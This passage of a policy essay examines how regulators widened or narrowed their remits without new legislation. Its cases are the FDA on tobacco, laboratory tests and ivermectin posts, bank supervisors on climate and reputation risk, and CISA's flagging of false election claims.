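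In 1992 the FDA offered faster approval for drugs against life-threatening illnesses, after complaints that AIDS drugs were taking too long. In return, companies had to accept conditions that the statute did not mention, such as supplying a drug only through specially trained doctors. Every month of delay could cost a company millions of dollars, and the industry never challenged the rules in court. Congress authorised the faster approvals in 1997.

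The 1992 rules fit the definition of reinterpretation, yet they caused little lasting conflict. They let patients get drugs sooner and companies sell them sooner. Perhaps the lack of a vote becomes a public issue mainly when somebody with money or a following stands to lose, and the tobacco industry had plenty of both.

### Tobacco

For most of the twentieth century, the FDA and its predecessor said they had no authority over tobacco, including cigarettes, unless the seller made medical claims for it. Officials took this position in 1914 and repeated it to Congress in 1965, 1972 and later. In 1977 an anti-smoking group petitioned the FDA to reverse this position, and the agency refused. An appeals court upheld the refusal, saying that any expansion of the statute was "the job of Congress".

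In August 1995 the FDA reversed its position on tobacco and proposed rules on its sale to young people. It received more than 700,000 comments and issued the final rules a year later. The 1938 Act defined a drug to include any article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine clearly affects the body, since it alters mood, sustains addiction and controls weight. Intent was harder to establish. The FDA argued that manufacturers intended these effects because anyone could foresee them, because most customers smoked to get them, and because the companies' own research and statements showed that they had designed cigarettes to deliver active doses. It therefore treated cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug and chose to regulate them under its device powers, which were more flexible than its drug powers.

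The FDA's rules were modest compared with the authority it claimed. Shops could not sell tobacco to anyone under 18 and had to check the photo identification of buyers under 27. The FDA also banned free samples, most vending machines, outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, and tobacco-brand sponsorship of sports and concerts. The agency found that 82% of adults who smoked had first tried a cigarette before they turned 18, and concluded that people who did not start in adolescence were unlikely ever to start. By its count, smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year.

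Tobacco manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued the FDA. A federal judge in North Carolina accepted the agency's authority over tobacco but not its advertising rules. An appeals court then ruled that the agency had no authority over tobacco, and the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000).

Justice O'Connor, who wrote for the majority, argued that the FDA's claim failed even if the companies had intended nicotine's effects, a question she left undecided. Under the Act, any drug or device on the market had to be safe for its intended use, and the FDA had found cigarettes unsafe. If the Act covered cigarettes, the FDA would therefore have to ban them. But Congress had passed six laws on tobacco since 1965, dealing with matters such as warnings and advertising, and had assumed in all of them that cigarettes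 would stay on sale. O'Connor concluded that the Act could not cover cigarettes.

The FDA answered that a ban would put millions of addicted smokers into withdrawal and probably create a black market in more dangerous cigarettes, so it was safer to leave cigarettes on sale and restrict them. The majority replied that the FDA was comparing policies, when the law required it to judge the product. A highly toxic cancer drug can pass that test because it may do the patient more good than harm, but a cigarette has no medical benefit to weigh against its danger.

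O'Connor also relied on the FDA's long history of denying that it had authority over tobacco. Congress had passed its tobacco laws after hearing FDA officials make these denials, and it had rejected several bills to grant the authority. She did not believe that Congress would hand over a decision of such economic and political importance "in so cryptic a fashion". Courts later developed this reasoning into the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make a decision of great significance.

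Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought that the definition of a drug plainly covered nicotine and that the Act's main purpose was to protect health. In his view, the FDA had earlier denied having authority over tobacco largely because it lacked proof that companies intended nicotine's effects. He also argued that voters could hold the president's administration to account for such a conspicuous decision. President Clinton had announced the proposal himself, and he won re-election soon after the final rules appeared. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein credited the FDA's action with "a high degree of democratic legitimacy". But voters weigh many issues in a presidential election, and Congress had several times considered giving the FDA this power and declined.

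In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority to regulate tobacco, with support from both parties. The Senate passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act by 79 votes to 17 and the House by 307 to 97. The Act also removed the contradiction that had defeated the FDA in court, by setting a separate standard for tobacco based on public health as a whole and barring the agency from banning cigarettes outright. Congress told the FDA to reissue its 1996 rules with some changes, and the agency did so in 2010.

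Much the same tobacco restrictions therefore had no valid authorisation in 1996 and a clear one in 2010. Tobacco is the best example of the difference between reinterpretation and statutory expansion, because so little else about the policy changed. It could also have been a good test of whether authorisation affects trust, but nobody measured each party's trust in the FDA over those 14 years for that purpose. Noah cites a survey from April 2000, within weeks of the ruling, in which more than 80% of respondents viewed the FDA favourably, the best result of any agency in the survey. The respondents had a particular interest in the FDA's work, such as medical professionals, company regulatory staff and the chronically ill. Defeat in court had evidently not ruined the agency's standing with them, but a single survey cannot show whether the tobacco dispute had lowered it, and smokers in tobacco-growing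 states may have felt differently.

### Laboratory-developed tests

The FDA again relied on reinterpretation for laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself instead of buying a finished kit. After the 1976 device law, the agency regulated kits but mostly left laboratories' own tests alone. According to Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the agency suggested in 1992 that it had authority over the tests, retreated when laboratories protested, and drafted a plan to regulate them in 2014. Two years later a House committee told it to stop and work with Congress on legislation. Congress considered one bill to create a new regulatory system for the tests and another to confirm that the device rules did not cover them, but passed neither.

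In 1976 hospital staff typically performed these tests by hand, in small numbers, for a single hospital. By the 2020s large companies were selling complex genetic tests across the country, and the FDA worried about missed diagnoses and wrong treatment. In May 2024 it added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products. The agency estimated that the change would affect 79,114 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost between $12.57 billion and $78.99 billion over two decades.

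On 31 March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the FDA's rule treating laboratory tests as medical devices. He held that a device is a physical object, whereas a laboratory test is a professional service that uses such objects. A radiologist's reading of an X-ray depends on a machine, but the reading isn't a device. Congress had also passed a separate law on laboratory standards in 1988, which would have been largely pointless if the FDA already had this power. And the FDA's interpretation implied that laboratories across the country had been breaking a criminal law for nearly fifty years, protected only by the agency's decision not to enforce it.

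The government's lawyers had argued that the two laws served different purposes. The 1988 law covers how well a laboratory performs a test, and the device law covers whether the test's result tells a doctor something about the patient's condition. Papagiannopoulos notes that no federal agency now regulates this second quality for most such tests. The Trump administration, which had inherited the rule, did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the old wording.

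The ruling also depended on a change in how judges treat agencies. From 1984, they generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was permissible. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, and Papagiannopoulos thinks the FDA might have won under the old approach. An agency can therefore lose legal authority for an interpretation without changing anything itself. Public belief in its right to act need not fall as a result, and in this dispute it probably didn't, since few people outside medicine can have known that the FDA had claimed the power.

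### The ivermectin posts

The FDA's posts on ivermectin, which millions of people heard about, raised a narrow legal question. Ivermectin is a drug against parasites, with versions for people and for animals. During the Covid-19 pandemic some Americans took it to treat the virus, and the FDA received reports of people who needed hospital care after dosing themselves with the livestock version. In August 2021 the agency posted a picture of a horse on Twitter with the message "You are not a horse" and an instruction to stop. FDA staff called it their most popular Twitter post ever.

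Three doctors who had prescribed the human version of ivermectin for Covid-19 sued over the US Food and Drug Administration's posts warning against that use. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses, and two of the three said pharmacies had refused to fill their prescriptions because of the posts. A district judge dismissed the case, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court revived it in *Apter v. Department of Health & Human Services* (2023).

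The appeal judges distinguished informing from advising. The FDA could tell the public that it had not approved ivermectin for Covid-19 and that large doses were dangerous, but it had identified no statute that let it tell people to stop taking a medicine. Its lawyers said the posts were purely informational, while conceding elsewhere that the posts had "provided recommendations". The lawyers also cited the agency's general mission of protecting public health, much as Hutt had done fifty years earlier, and the judges replied that a statement of purpose does not confer a power.

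The court decided only that the doctors had a plausible claim and could continue their lawsuit. It left open whether they had suffered the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue. The two sides settled in March 2024, on terms recorded in a *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2024) filed in the Texas district court. The FDA agreed to delete the horse posts and withdraw its longer consumer notice about ivermectin. It kept the right to publish a revised notice and admitted no wrongdoing.

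No court ever gave a final ruling on whether the posts exceeded the FDA's mandate. But social media accounts with large followings announced that a court had found the agency guilty of breaking the law, and fact-checkers at Science Feedback corrected them. Some lawyers also overstated the result. Berman and Heisey (2024), in *Apter v. Department of Health and Human Services*, describe it as a holding that the FDA lacks general authority to make pronouncements on public health, although the judges expressly accepted that the agency may inform the public. The judges contributed to the confusion by ending their opinion with the statement that even "tweet-sized doses" of personalised medical advice were beyond the agency's authority.

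The posts are hard to call mission creep, because warning people about unapproved uses of a drug is close to the centre of the FDA's work. The doctors objected to the form of the warning. Yet this small departure, if it was one, drew far more public attention than a rule covering some 79,000 laboratory tests. An agency can evidently get into a public fight over its mandate without straying far from its original purpose, if the subject already divides people. Any effect on trust is harder to establish. Polls from the pandemic years show that supporters of the two parties differed in their trust in health agencies, but they were also divided then over vaccines, masks and school closures.

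### The FDA in 2026

The FDA now regulates about $1 trillion worth of products a year. These include drugs, vaccines, medical devices, animal medicines, cosmetics, tobacco, products that emit radiation, and nearly all food except meat, poultry, catfish and some egg products, which the Department of Agriculture regulates. Congress made the latest notable additions in 2022, when it extended the agency's tobacco powers to synthetic nicotine and strengthened its powers over cosmetics.

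The FDA's leadership is much less settled than its remit. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026, and his temporary replacement, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation that took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). The new acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, is an adviser to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary (Scripps News, *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). In November the White House had withdrawn its nominee for the permanent post, Heidi Overton, after support wavered among Republican senators (KSBY, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton*, 2026).

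Vacancies at the top of the FDA are not new. Noah observed in 2008 that the agency had lacked a permanent head for much of the previous decade. These vacancies matter for politicisation because a new commissioner can choose which rules to enforce without changing the agency's mandate. Voters may then come to see the agency as belonging to one party, even though its legal powers are the same.

### A regulator that lost part of its remit

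The UK's Food Standards Agency is an example of mission creep in reverse. It opened in 2000, after the BSE ("mad cow disease") epidemic had convinced many people that the agriculture ministry could not both promote farming and police food. The Food Standards Act 1999 made the agency responsible for protecting the public from health risks connected with eating food, and the government's plans for it had included nutrition from the start. The agency pressed manufacturers to use less salt and promoted "traffic light" labels, which use red, amber and green to show how much fat, sugar and salt a product contains. Parts of the food industry fought the labels.

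In 2010 the new Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition government moved nutrition policy in England from the Food Standards Agency to the Department of Health, and food labelling unrelated to safety to the environment and food ministry. The agency kept food safety, and in Scotland and Northern Ireland it also kept nutrition. Ministers reorganised departments without asking Parliament to rewrite the agency's founding purpose, so the change was political redirection towards a narrower job. Ministers said that one department should run public health policy, while critics suspected that the food industry had got its way.

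Nutrition had been part of the original design, so removing it did not correct mission creep. But Parliament had authorised the work only in broad terms, which made it easy to take away. The FDA's authority over tobacco is much harder to remove, because Congress wrote it into law in detail and would have to vote again to repeal it.

The Food Standards Agency's remit was narrowed in 2010, but it is hard to tell whether this earned the agency more trust. Any later change in public trust might instead be due to the budget cuts of the same years or to the horse meat that Irish inspectors found in January 2013 in beef burgers on sale in British supermarkets. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported later in 2013 that the 2010 division of responsibilities had caused confusion.

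## Case histories of financial supervisors

American bank supervisors have a vaguer mandate than the FDA, whose statutes name the kinds of product it regulates. The law requires them to keep banks safe and sound but mostly leaves them to decide what would make a bank unsafe. By 2021 they had interpreted that duty to cover two unexpected concerns, a bank's public image and climate change. By the end of 2025 they had dropped both. They made both changes without a new law.

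### What bank supervision is for

A bank lends money for years at a time, but its depositors can ask for their money back at any moment. If enough of them fear that the bank will fail, their withdrawals can make it fail, and the panic may spread to healthy banks. Governments insure deposits to prevent this, but insured depositors have little reason to care what risks their bank takes, so supervisors check those risks for them. Examiners review a bank's loans, grade its condition and privately tell its managers what to fix.

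Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises the remaining state banks and the companies that own banks.

Before 2008, supervisors mostly looked at banks one at a time. The financial crisis showed that banks which seemed sound individually could all be exposed to the same bad mortgages. Lawmakers responded by making supervisors responsible for the stability of the whole financial system as well. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to set stricter rules for the largest banks and run yearly stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. It also created a council of regulators to look for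 emerging threats. The European Union put the European Central Bank in charge of supervising the euro area's largest banks from 2014. Legislation authorized these expansions, but a law that tells officials to look for dangers nobody has yet identified leaves much to their judgment.

### Climate change as a financial risk

In 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, argued that climate change already fell within supervisors' remit. Floods and fires destroy the property that secures banks' loans. A rapid move away from fossil fuels would cut the value of oil companies and power stations, leaving some of those borrowers unable to repay. Supervisors already expect banks to manage every large risk, whatever its source, so on this view they need no new power to ask about climate change, just as they need none to ask about falling house prices.

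The argument that climate change endangers banks is weakest on timing. Many bank loans mature within a few years, while the worst climate damage is decades away, so a bank may have time to charge more or leave a flood-prone area. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, said in 2023 that climate change was real but not a serious danger to large banks. People on both sides also often overlooked that the argument only justifies protecting banks from climate change, and that using a central bank's powers to reduce emissions needs some other legal ground.

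The Federal Reserve mostly kept to protecting banks. In December 2020, weeks after Joe Biden's election, it joined the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors founded in Paris three years earlier. Democrats praised the move, according to Banking Exchange's *The Federal Reserve to pull out of climate coalition*. In January 2023 Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, promised that it would not become a "climate policymaker". That year it had the six largest banks estimate their losses from severe storms and from a fast energy transition, but the results did not affect how much capital they had to hold. In October the three American agencies issued principles on managing climate risk for banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

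The ECB did more, and it had more legal basis for doing so. The EU treaties make price stability its main task and supporting the EU's general economic policies, whose aims include protecting the environment, a secondary one. It made little use of the secondary task for two decades, mentioning it in only 11 speeches between 1998 and 2019, according to van ‘t Klooster and Monnet (2024), in *Mandates are Never Narrow*. After a strategy review in 2021, the ECB openly took on climate change. From October 2022 it tilted its corporate bond purchases towards companies with better climate records, which goes beyond protecting banks. Its supervisors also set banks deadlines for assessing their climate risks, and in November 2025 they imposed penalty payments of €187,650 on the Spanish bank Abanca for missing one.

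### Opposition in the Senate and the Federal Reserve's retreat

Republican senators saw even the Federal Reserve's cautious approach to climate risk as a step towards steering credit away from oil and coal. In 2021 Pat Toomey, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, demanded records from several regional Federal Reserve banks about their research on climate change and racial justice, which he considered outside their mandate.

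In January 2022 President Biden nominated Sarah Bloom Raskin to be the Federal Reserve's head of supervision. She had argued in 2020 that the Fed's pandemic lending should not prop up oil and gas companies. Republicans boycotted the committee's vote on her nomination, officially over her work for a financial technology firm. She withdrew after Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, opposed her because of her views on energy. Her defeat showed that a nominee could lose the job over a record on climate, even though the Senate had passed no law on the subject.

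On 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that it had left the Network for Greening the Financial System. It said the network's work had broadened to cover issues "outside of the Board's statutory mandate". The governors had voted 5–0 to leave, with two abstaining (Yung, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*). The FDIC left four days later.

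The Federal Reserve was in effect accusing the NGFS of mission creep. The charge is only partly convincing. The network had taken up new subjects, such as the loss of nature, but it already aimed to steer finance towards a greener economy when the Federal Reserve joined. The Federal Reserve's departure also changed little in practice. The network has mostly produced reports and climate scenarios, as BusinessWorld's *Global central banks’ green push hits hurdle as Federal Reserve drops out* noted, and the Federal Reserve had led none of its work.

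Regulators also dropped the rest of the climate programme. The OCC abandoned the 2023 principles in March 2025, and all three agencies withdrew them in October, saying that existing standards already required banks to manage their risks. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and its former head of supervision, refused to support the withdrawal. In *Statement on the rescission of the principles for climate-related financial risk management*, Barr (2025) called the decision "short-sighted" and pointed to Hurricane Helene, the California wildfires and the floods in central Texas, all of which happened after the agencies issued the principles.

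Elyse Schupak of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, believes that the Federal Reserve gave way to political pressure. In *The Federal Reserve's Approach to Climate Is a Stain on Its Independence*, she points out that Powell still believed in climate risk. In February 2025, a few weeks after the exit, he told Congress that people in some regions would one day be unable to get a mortgage. She also reports that the Federal Reserve dissolved four internal committees on climate risk.

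The retreat looks like anticipation of political redirection, though it does not strictly count as redirection because the Federal Reserve left the NGFS before the new president could order anything. It had joined in the weeks between one presidential election and the inauguration, and it left in the same weeks four years later. The law and the chair were the same both times. Someone who knew only those two dates could reasonably conclude that the election results had mattered more than the evidence on risk.

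### Restraint against a wider reading

Binder and Skinner wrote in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was considering work on climate change, inequality and diversity. Part of their case rests on their survey, and much of it on the few other constraints on a central bank. Nobody elects its leaders, and courts seldom hear challenges to monetary policy. They argue that the public tolerates this on the understanding that officials will apply technical expertise and make few value judgments. They therefore want the Federal Reserve to read its mandates narrowly, even where a broader reading would be lawful. Like Tirole, they fear that it will otherwise lose some of its powers. Scholars who disagree, such as Peter Conti-Brown and David Wishnick, want it to experiment at the edge of its authority and build expertise in problems close to its core duties.

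Van 't Klooster and Monnet argue that a central bank's mandate cannot be read narrowly. A phrase like "price stability" leaves open which price changes the bank should react to and how quickly. Volatile energy prices cause most short-term shocks to the price level. Raising interest rates in response makes clean energy projects in particular harder to finance, which could lead to more climate damage and more price shocks later. A central bank can choose not to consider these effects, but "merely choosing not to do so does not make the mandate shrink". Like Lee, they cite the supervisors who stood by before 2008 as a reason to fear passive officials too.

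They nevertheless criticise the ECB, which they say "effectively assigned itself a climate mandate" in 2021 and hardly discussed it with the EU's elected bodies. They propose involving more people in interpreting the mandate. The European Parliament would demand impact assessments of new programmes and work with the Council, which represents member governments, to rank the ECB's secondary aims. An advisory credit council would provide rival expertise. The politicians would make proposals rather than give instructions, to preserve the bank's independence.

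Neither side wants unelected officials to settle the question alone, but they disagree about whether inaction is neutral. Van 't Klooster and Monnet have the stronger logical argument, because a vague mandate has to be interpreted. That doesn't settle the issue of legitimacy, since the public may blame a central bank more for doing something unfamiliar than for failing to do something familiar. Experiments on green central banking test this more directly than arguments about legal texts can.

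Dropping its climate work did little to reduce political pressure on the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations about her mortgages, which she denied. His main complaint about the Federal Reserve was that it kept interest rates too high, and setting rates is its most traditional task. Avoiding newer issues such as climate may protect a central bank from some critics, but it offers little protection against a president who objects to how the bank does its core work.

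### Why Europe reacted differently

The two central banks took up climate change within about a year of each other and for much the same reasons, but their legal settings were quite different.

| | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Main goals of monetary policy | Maximum employment, stable prices, moderate long-term interest rates | Price stability |
| Secondary goals | None | Support for the EU's general economic policies, including environmental protection |
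| Source of the mandate | Acts of Congress | EU treaties, plus EU legislation on bank supervision |
| Who can rewrite it | Congress, by an ordinary law | All EU member states, by changing the treaties |
| Who chooses the leaders | The president, with the Senate's consent | Euro-area governments jointly, plus each country's central bank governor |

Unlike the Federal Reserve, the ECB could point to the word "environment" in its founding texts. Federal Reserve officials had to argue from safety and soundness alone, which, on climate change, covers only the banks' exposure to it.

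ECB officials could also claim to be serving a climate policy that elected politicians had already agreed on. In 2021 the European Parliament voted by 442 to 203 for a law binding the EU to cut its net emissions to zero by 2050, with backing from the main centre-left and centre-right parties. The largest American climate law, passed in 2022, got no Republican votes, and the next Republican Congress undid much of it. A Federal Reserve official who claimed to be serving an agreed climate policy would therefore have been naming one party's policy.

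Opponents in Washington also had more ways to act on their objections. A single senator could sink a nominee, and a simple majority in each chamber of Congress could in principle rewrite the mandate. In Europe, critics such as Jens Weidmann, who led Germany's central bank until 2021, could object to green monetary policy but had no comparable power.

A study of G20 central banks by researchers at Berkeley and University College London, cited by Schupak, supports the political explanation. It found that how much a central bank did to manage climate risk correlated with its country's climate politics, not with its economy's exposure to the energy transition. This suggests that politics partly explains both the ECB's activism and the Federal Reserve's retreat. The quiet reaction among European politicians is weak evidence about public opinion, since much of the public may not know that the ECB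 has a climate policy.

### How reputation became a risk

American supervisors took up climate change publicly, with speeches and press releases, but they had adopted reputation risk decades earlier with little notice. In 1995 the OCC reorganised its examinations around nine kinds of risk, as the agencies recount in the Federal Register (2026). Most were financial, such as the risk that borrowers default or that interest rates move. The last was reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity would drive away customers or otherwise hurt a bank's finances. The FDIC added reputation risk to its manuals in the same decade.

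Banks can reasonably worry about public disapproval of their customers, but problems arise when an examiner asks about it. Nobody can measure disapproval in advance, so the examiner asks what controls the bank has over customers who might attract criticism. The bank needs good ratings from its examiners, and a single payday lender or gun shop brings in little revenue, so dropping the customer often costs less than arguing. Because examinations are confidential, the customer may never learn the reason. No official has to give an order, so it is very hard to show afterwards how often this happened.

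Operation Choke Point turned the worry about mission creep into a political cause. The Department of Justice began it in 2013 to stop fraudulent merchants from taking money out of people's bank accounts, and sent more than fifty subpoenas to banks and payment companies. In 2011 the FDIC had published a list of merchant types that it associated with high risk, which included sellers of firearms, ammunition, tobacco and pornography as well as Ponzi schemes. House Republicans concluded that the government was using banks to shut down lawful trades it disliked.

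The FDIC withdrew its list of high-risk merchant categories in 2014, and the Department of Justice ended Operation Choke Point in 2017. The FDIC's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation, but that its list had led some bankers to believe the agency wanted them to avoid the merchants on it. If that is right, a few lines in a supervisory journal caused much of the damage. An agency can widen its influence this way without anyone inside it deciding to.

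A later case in New York was less ambiguous. After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, the state's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby. The association sued, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that it had a plausible claim that Vullo had violated its freedom of speech. Justice Sotomayor, one of the court's liberals, wrote the opinion. Unanimity is rare on matters involving guns, and here it suggests that objections to this use of supervision need not be partisan.

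By then "debanking" had become the general term for banks closing or refusing accounts because of who the customer was. Cryptocurrency firms complained that Biden's regulators had cut them off, and Republican staff in the House called this "Operation Chokepoint 2.0" in a 2025 report. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee published their own analysis that year, based on consumers' complaints about debanking.

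### A correction by executive order

The OCC dropped reputation risk from its examinations in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2025) announced the same change in June. In August, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14331* (2025) gave regulators 180 days to remove the concept from their manuals and guidance, and named Operation Choke Point as an example of regulators pushing banks away from lawful customers. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed a rule to make the removal binding, and in April the OCC and the FDIC adopted a joint rule that did so.

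Under the joint rule, the two agencies may not criticise a bank over reputation risk, or encourage it to drop a customer because of the customer's political or religious views or constitutionally protected speech. The agencies said in the Federal Register that examiners had no consistent way to judge reputation risk, and that it drew attention away from financial dangers. The OCC also reported that its reputation ratings did not improve predictions of which banks would fail beyond the standard ratings of capital, loans, management, earnings and liquidity. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because a scandal may already have lowered the management score, and a bank that survived by acting on a warning about its reputation would not show up among the failures.

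The agencies also argued that when a regulator takes sides in a public controversy, the side it decides against will lose faith in it, and that this harm to "public legitimacy" outweighs any danger from ignoring reputation risk. Agencies rarely give this as an official reason for narrowing their own work. These agencies took the reasoning from a public comment on the draft and did not base it on surveys. Most of the comment letters supported the rule, but people who write to regulators are seldom typical of the public.

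The removal was political redirection, at least in part. The president ordered it without new law, and the two agencies described their rule as a response to the order's concerns. But the OCC and the Federal Reserve had acted before the order, though under the same administration. And since Congress had never asked supervisors to examine banks' reputations, regulators had adopted the practice on their own authority and could properly drop it the same way. The rule was not mission creep, because it ended an activity without changing the statutory purpose.

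The rest of the order is harder to defend in those terms. It also told regulators to find banks that had engaged in "politicized or unlawful debanking" and to punish those that had broken the law. The definition includes refusing a lawful business for political reasons, which federal law does not generally forbid. When the OCC published preliminary findings in December 2025, the Georgetown law professor Adam Levitin told Banking Dive they were a "nothing burger" and the banks' conduct was "100% legal". Regulators were now judging banks' motives for refusing customers, just after they had stopped judging which customers would embarrass a bank.

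The OCC has some legal basis for regulating which customers banks turn away, because the Dodd-Frank Act added "fair access to financial services" to its duties. How broadly it interprets that duty depends on who is in office. In January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, the OCC approved a rule that would have stopped the largest banks from refusing to serve whole industries. Two weeks later, under Biden, it put the rule on hold.

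The OCC's full report appeared in October 2026, three weeks before the midterm elections. Its staff had reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages from nine large banks. According to *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026), they found refusals affecting customers on both the left and the right. PNC turned down a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners. Capital One declined to serve a gun rights organisation and groups that supported abortion rights. The OCC could not say how common such refusals were, and in some cases it had not shown that politics was the cause.

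Either party could have based a complaint on that evidence, but Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, presented it as one party's cause. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) recounts that he discussed the findings in Kentucky beside a Republican congressman and representatives of the coal and firearms industries, and said that the Trump administration was "committed to ending the weaponization of finance". Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) reports that banking experts saw political motives in the report. By the agencies' own reasoning about public legitimacy, presenting the findings this way risked losing the other side's trust.

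Supporters of the order expect its effects to be easy to undo. In *Inside the White House’s executive order on debanking* (2025), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, urges Congress to write the policy into law so that a future administration cannot reverse it. The European Union settled part of the same question by legislation in 2014, when it gave every legal resident the right to a basic payment account. That right does not cover businesses, so a European gun shop could still lose its bank account.

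## Case histories of bodies that police online content

Bank examiners could lead a bank to drop a lawful customer without giving an order. Critics say American officials did the same kind of thing when they reported false claims to social media companies. Most of the dispute concerns the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose main job is to defend computer networks and infrastructure such as power grids. An industry database of terrorist material and an Australian regulator also began with a narrow harm and later took on others, but the political consequences were much milder.

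### CISA and the reporting of false claims

CISA's work on elections began as a response to Russian operatives who probed state election systems during the 2016 presidential campaign. In January 2017 the outgoing homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, designated election systems as critical infrastructure so that federal staff could help states secure them. In November 2018 Congress turned the part of the department that did this work into CISA. *How a Government Agency You've Never Heard of Censored Everyday Americans*, a hostile account in the Washington Free Beacon, reports that the law passed both chambers unanimously and dates the agency's mission creep to almost the same time.

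CISA's founding law covered threats to infrastructure, and Congress did not vote to extend it to false claims. Staff reasoned that a post giving the wrong election date can keep people from voting much as a hacked voter roll can, so they began to treat such posts as threats to the election system. State and local officials sent CISA examples, which it forwarded to the platforms, a practice staff called "switchboarding". Republican senators, including Senator Marshall, later objected in a letter to this practice and to a "misinformation reporting portal" that CISA had seriously considered.

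The department had at first concentrated on foreign propaganda. In January 2021 CISA reorganised its team to cover "mis-, dis- and malinformation" from any source, including Americans. That November its director, Jen Easterly, told a conference that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure", meaning people's ability to tell what is true. Her remark is a clear example of reinterpretation, because a power to protect infrastructure has hardly any limits if infrastructure includes what people believe.

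CISA first suffered political damage before that remark, and from work much closer to its purpose. During the 2020 election it ran a web page called Rumor Control, which corrected false claims about how officials count votes. After the agency joined a statement calling the election the most secure in American history, President Trump dismissed its director, Christopher Krebs, whom he had appointed. An agency that defends elections could hardly have stayed silent about whether someone had tampered with the count, so CISA would probably have been politicised to some extent whatever it did about social media.

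### The Disinformation Governance Board

In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, announced a Disinformation Governance Board. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had created it by memorandum, without a vote in Congress. The board was a working group for coordinating the department's responses to false claims about subjects such as elections and natural disasters. Officials said it had no power to give orders and would not monitor Americans.

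Republicans compared the board to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and attacked its director, Nina Jankowicz, for partisan remarks. The department suspended the board after three weeks and abolished it in August. Outside advisers had told Mayorkas that the department needed to counter disinformation but did not need the board. The name surely made the backlash worse. Like the FDA's ivermectin posts, the board barely changed what officials could do. It drew far more anger than CISA's emails to platforms, which hardly anyone knew about at the time.

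### The critics' case and the officials' defence

In June 2023, the Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee published its case against CISA. Its members argued that the agency had moved far beyond monitoring foreign disinformation and was policing what Americans said, in violation of the First Amendment, The Washington Times (2023) reported. In a letter to Mayorkas that August, the House Judiciary Committee (2023) added that CISA had flagged political speech by Americans, including posts by Trump in 2020. Mayorkas had testified that the agency used switchboarding in 2018 and 2020 but no longer did so. The committee responded by citing emails from February 2021 in which CISA officials were still flagging posts.

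The critics' strongest point is that platforms can't easily treat a message from a security agency as an ordinary tip, because they depend on the government's goodwill over competition law, privacy rules and much else. This holds even if every flagged post was false. The Free Beacon reports that CISA moved switchboarding to a non-profit group that it funded, to reduce its legal risk.

Officials answered that they were only passing on messages. By the 2020 election, a notice in CISA's emails said that the agency neither had nor sought the ability to remove content and that it made no recommendation about it. The platforms applied their own rules and could ignore what they received. Local election officials, many of them Republicans, had asked for the help because a county clerk who finds a post with the wrong polling hours has no easy way to reach Facebook.

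Both of the election years in which CISA admitted switchboarding fell in Trump's first term, which also fits badly with the partisan story. Yet the Louisiana Attorney General condemned "Biden-era coercion tactics" in *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, which announced the settlement of a lawsuit over this work. The practice became one party's grievance only after the platforms had restricted many conservative accounts and the presidency had changed hands.

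### *Murthy v. Missouri* and the retreat

The lawsuit reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued dozens of officials at CISA, the FBI, the CDC, the White House and elsewhere. They said the government had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. In July 2023, a district judge banned most such contact with platforms. The Fifth Circuit narrowed the ban and left CISA out, then added it a month later.

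The justices overturned the ban in June 2024 by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri* tally. They did not decide whether any official had broken the law. They ruled on standing, the requirement that people who sue have suffered or will suffer an injury that the defendant caused and the court can repair. The plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of a particular official's actions.

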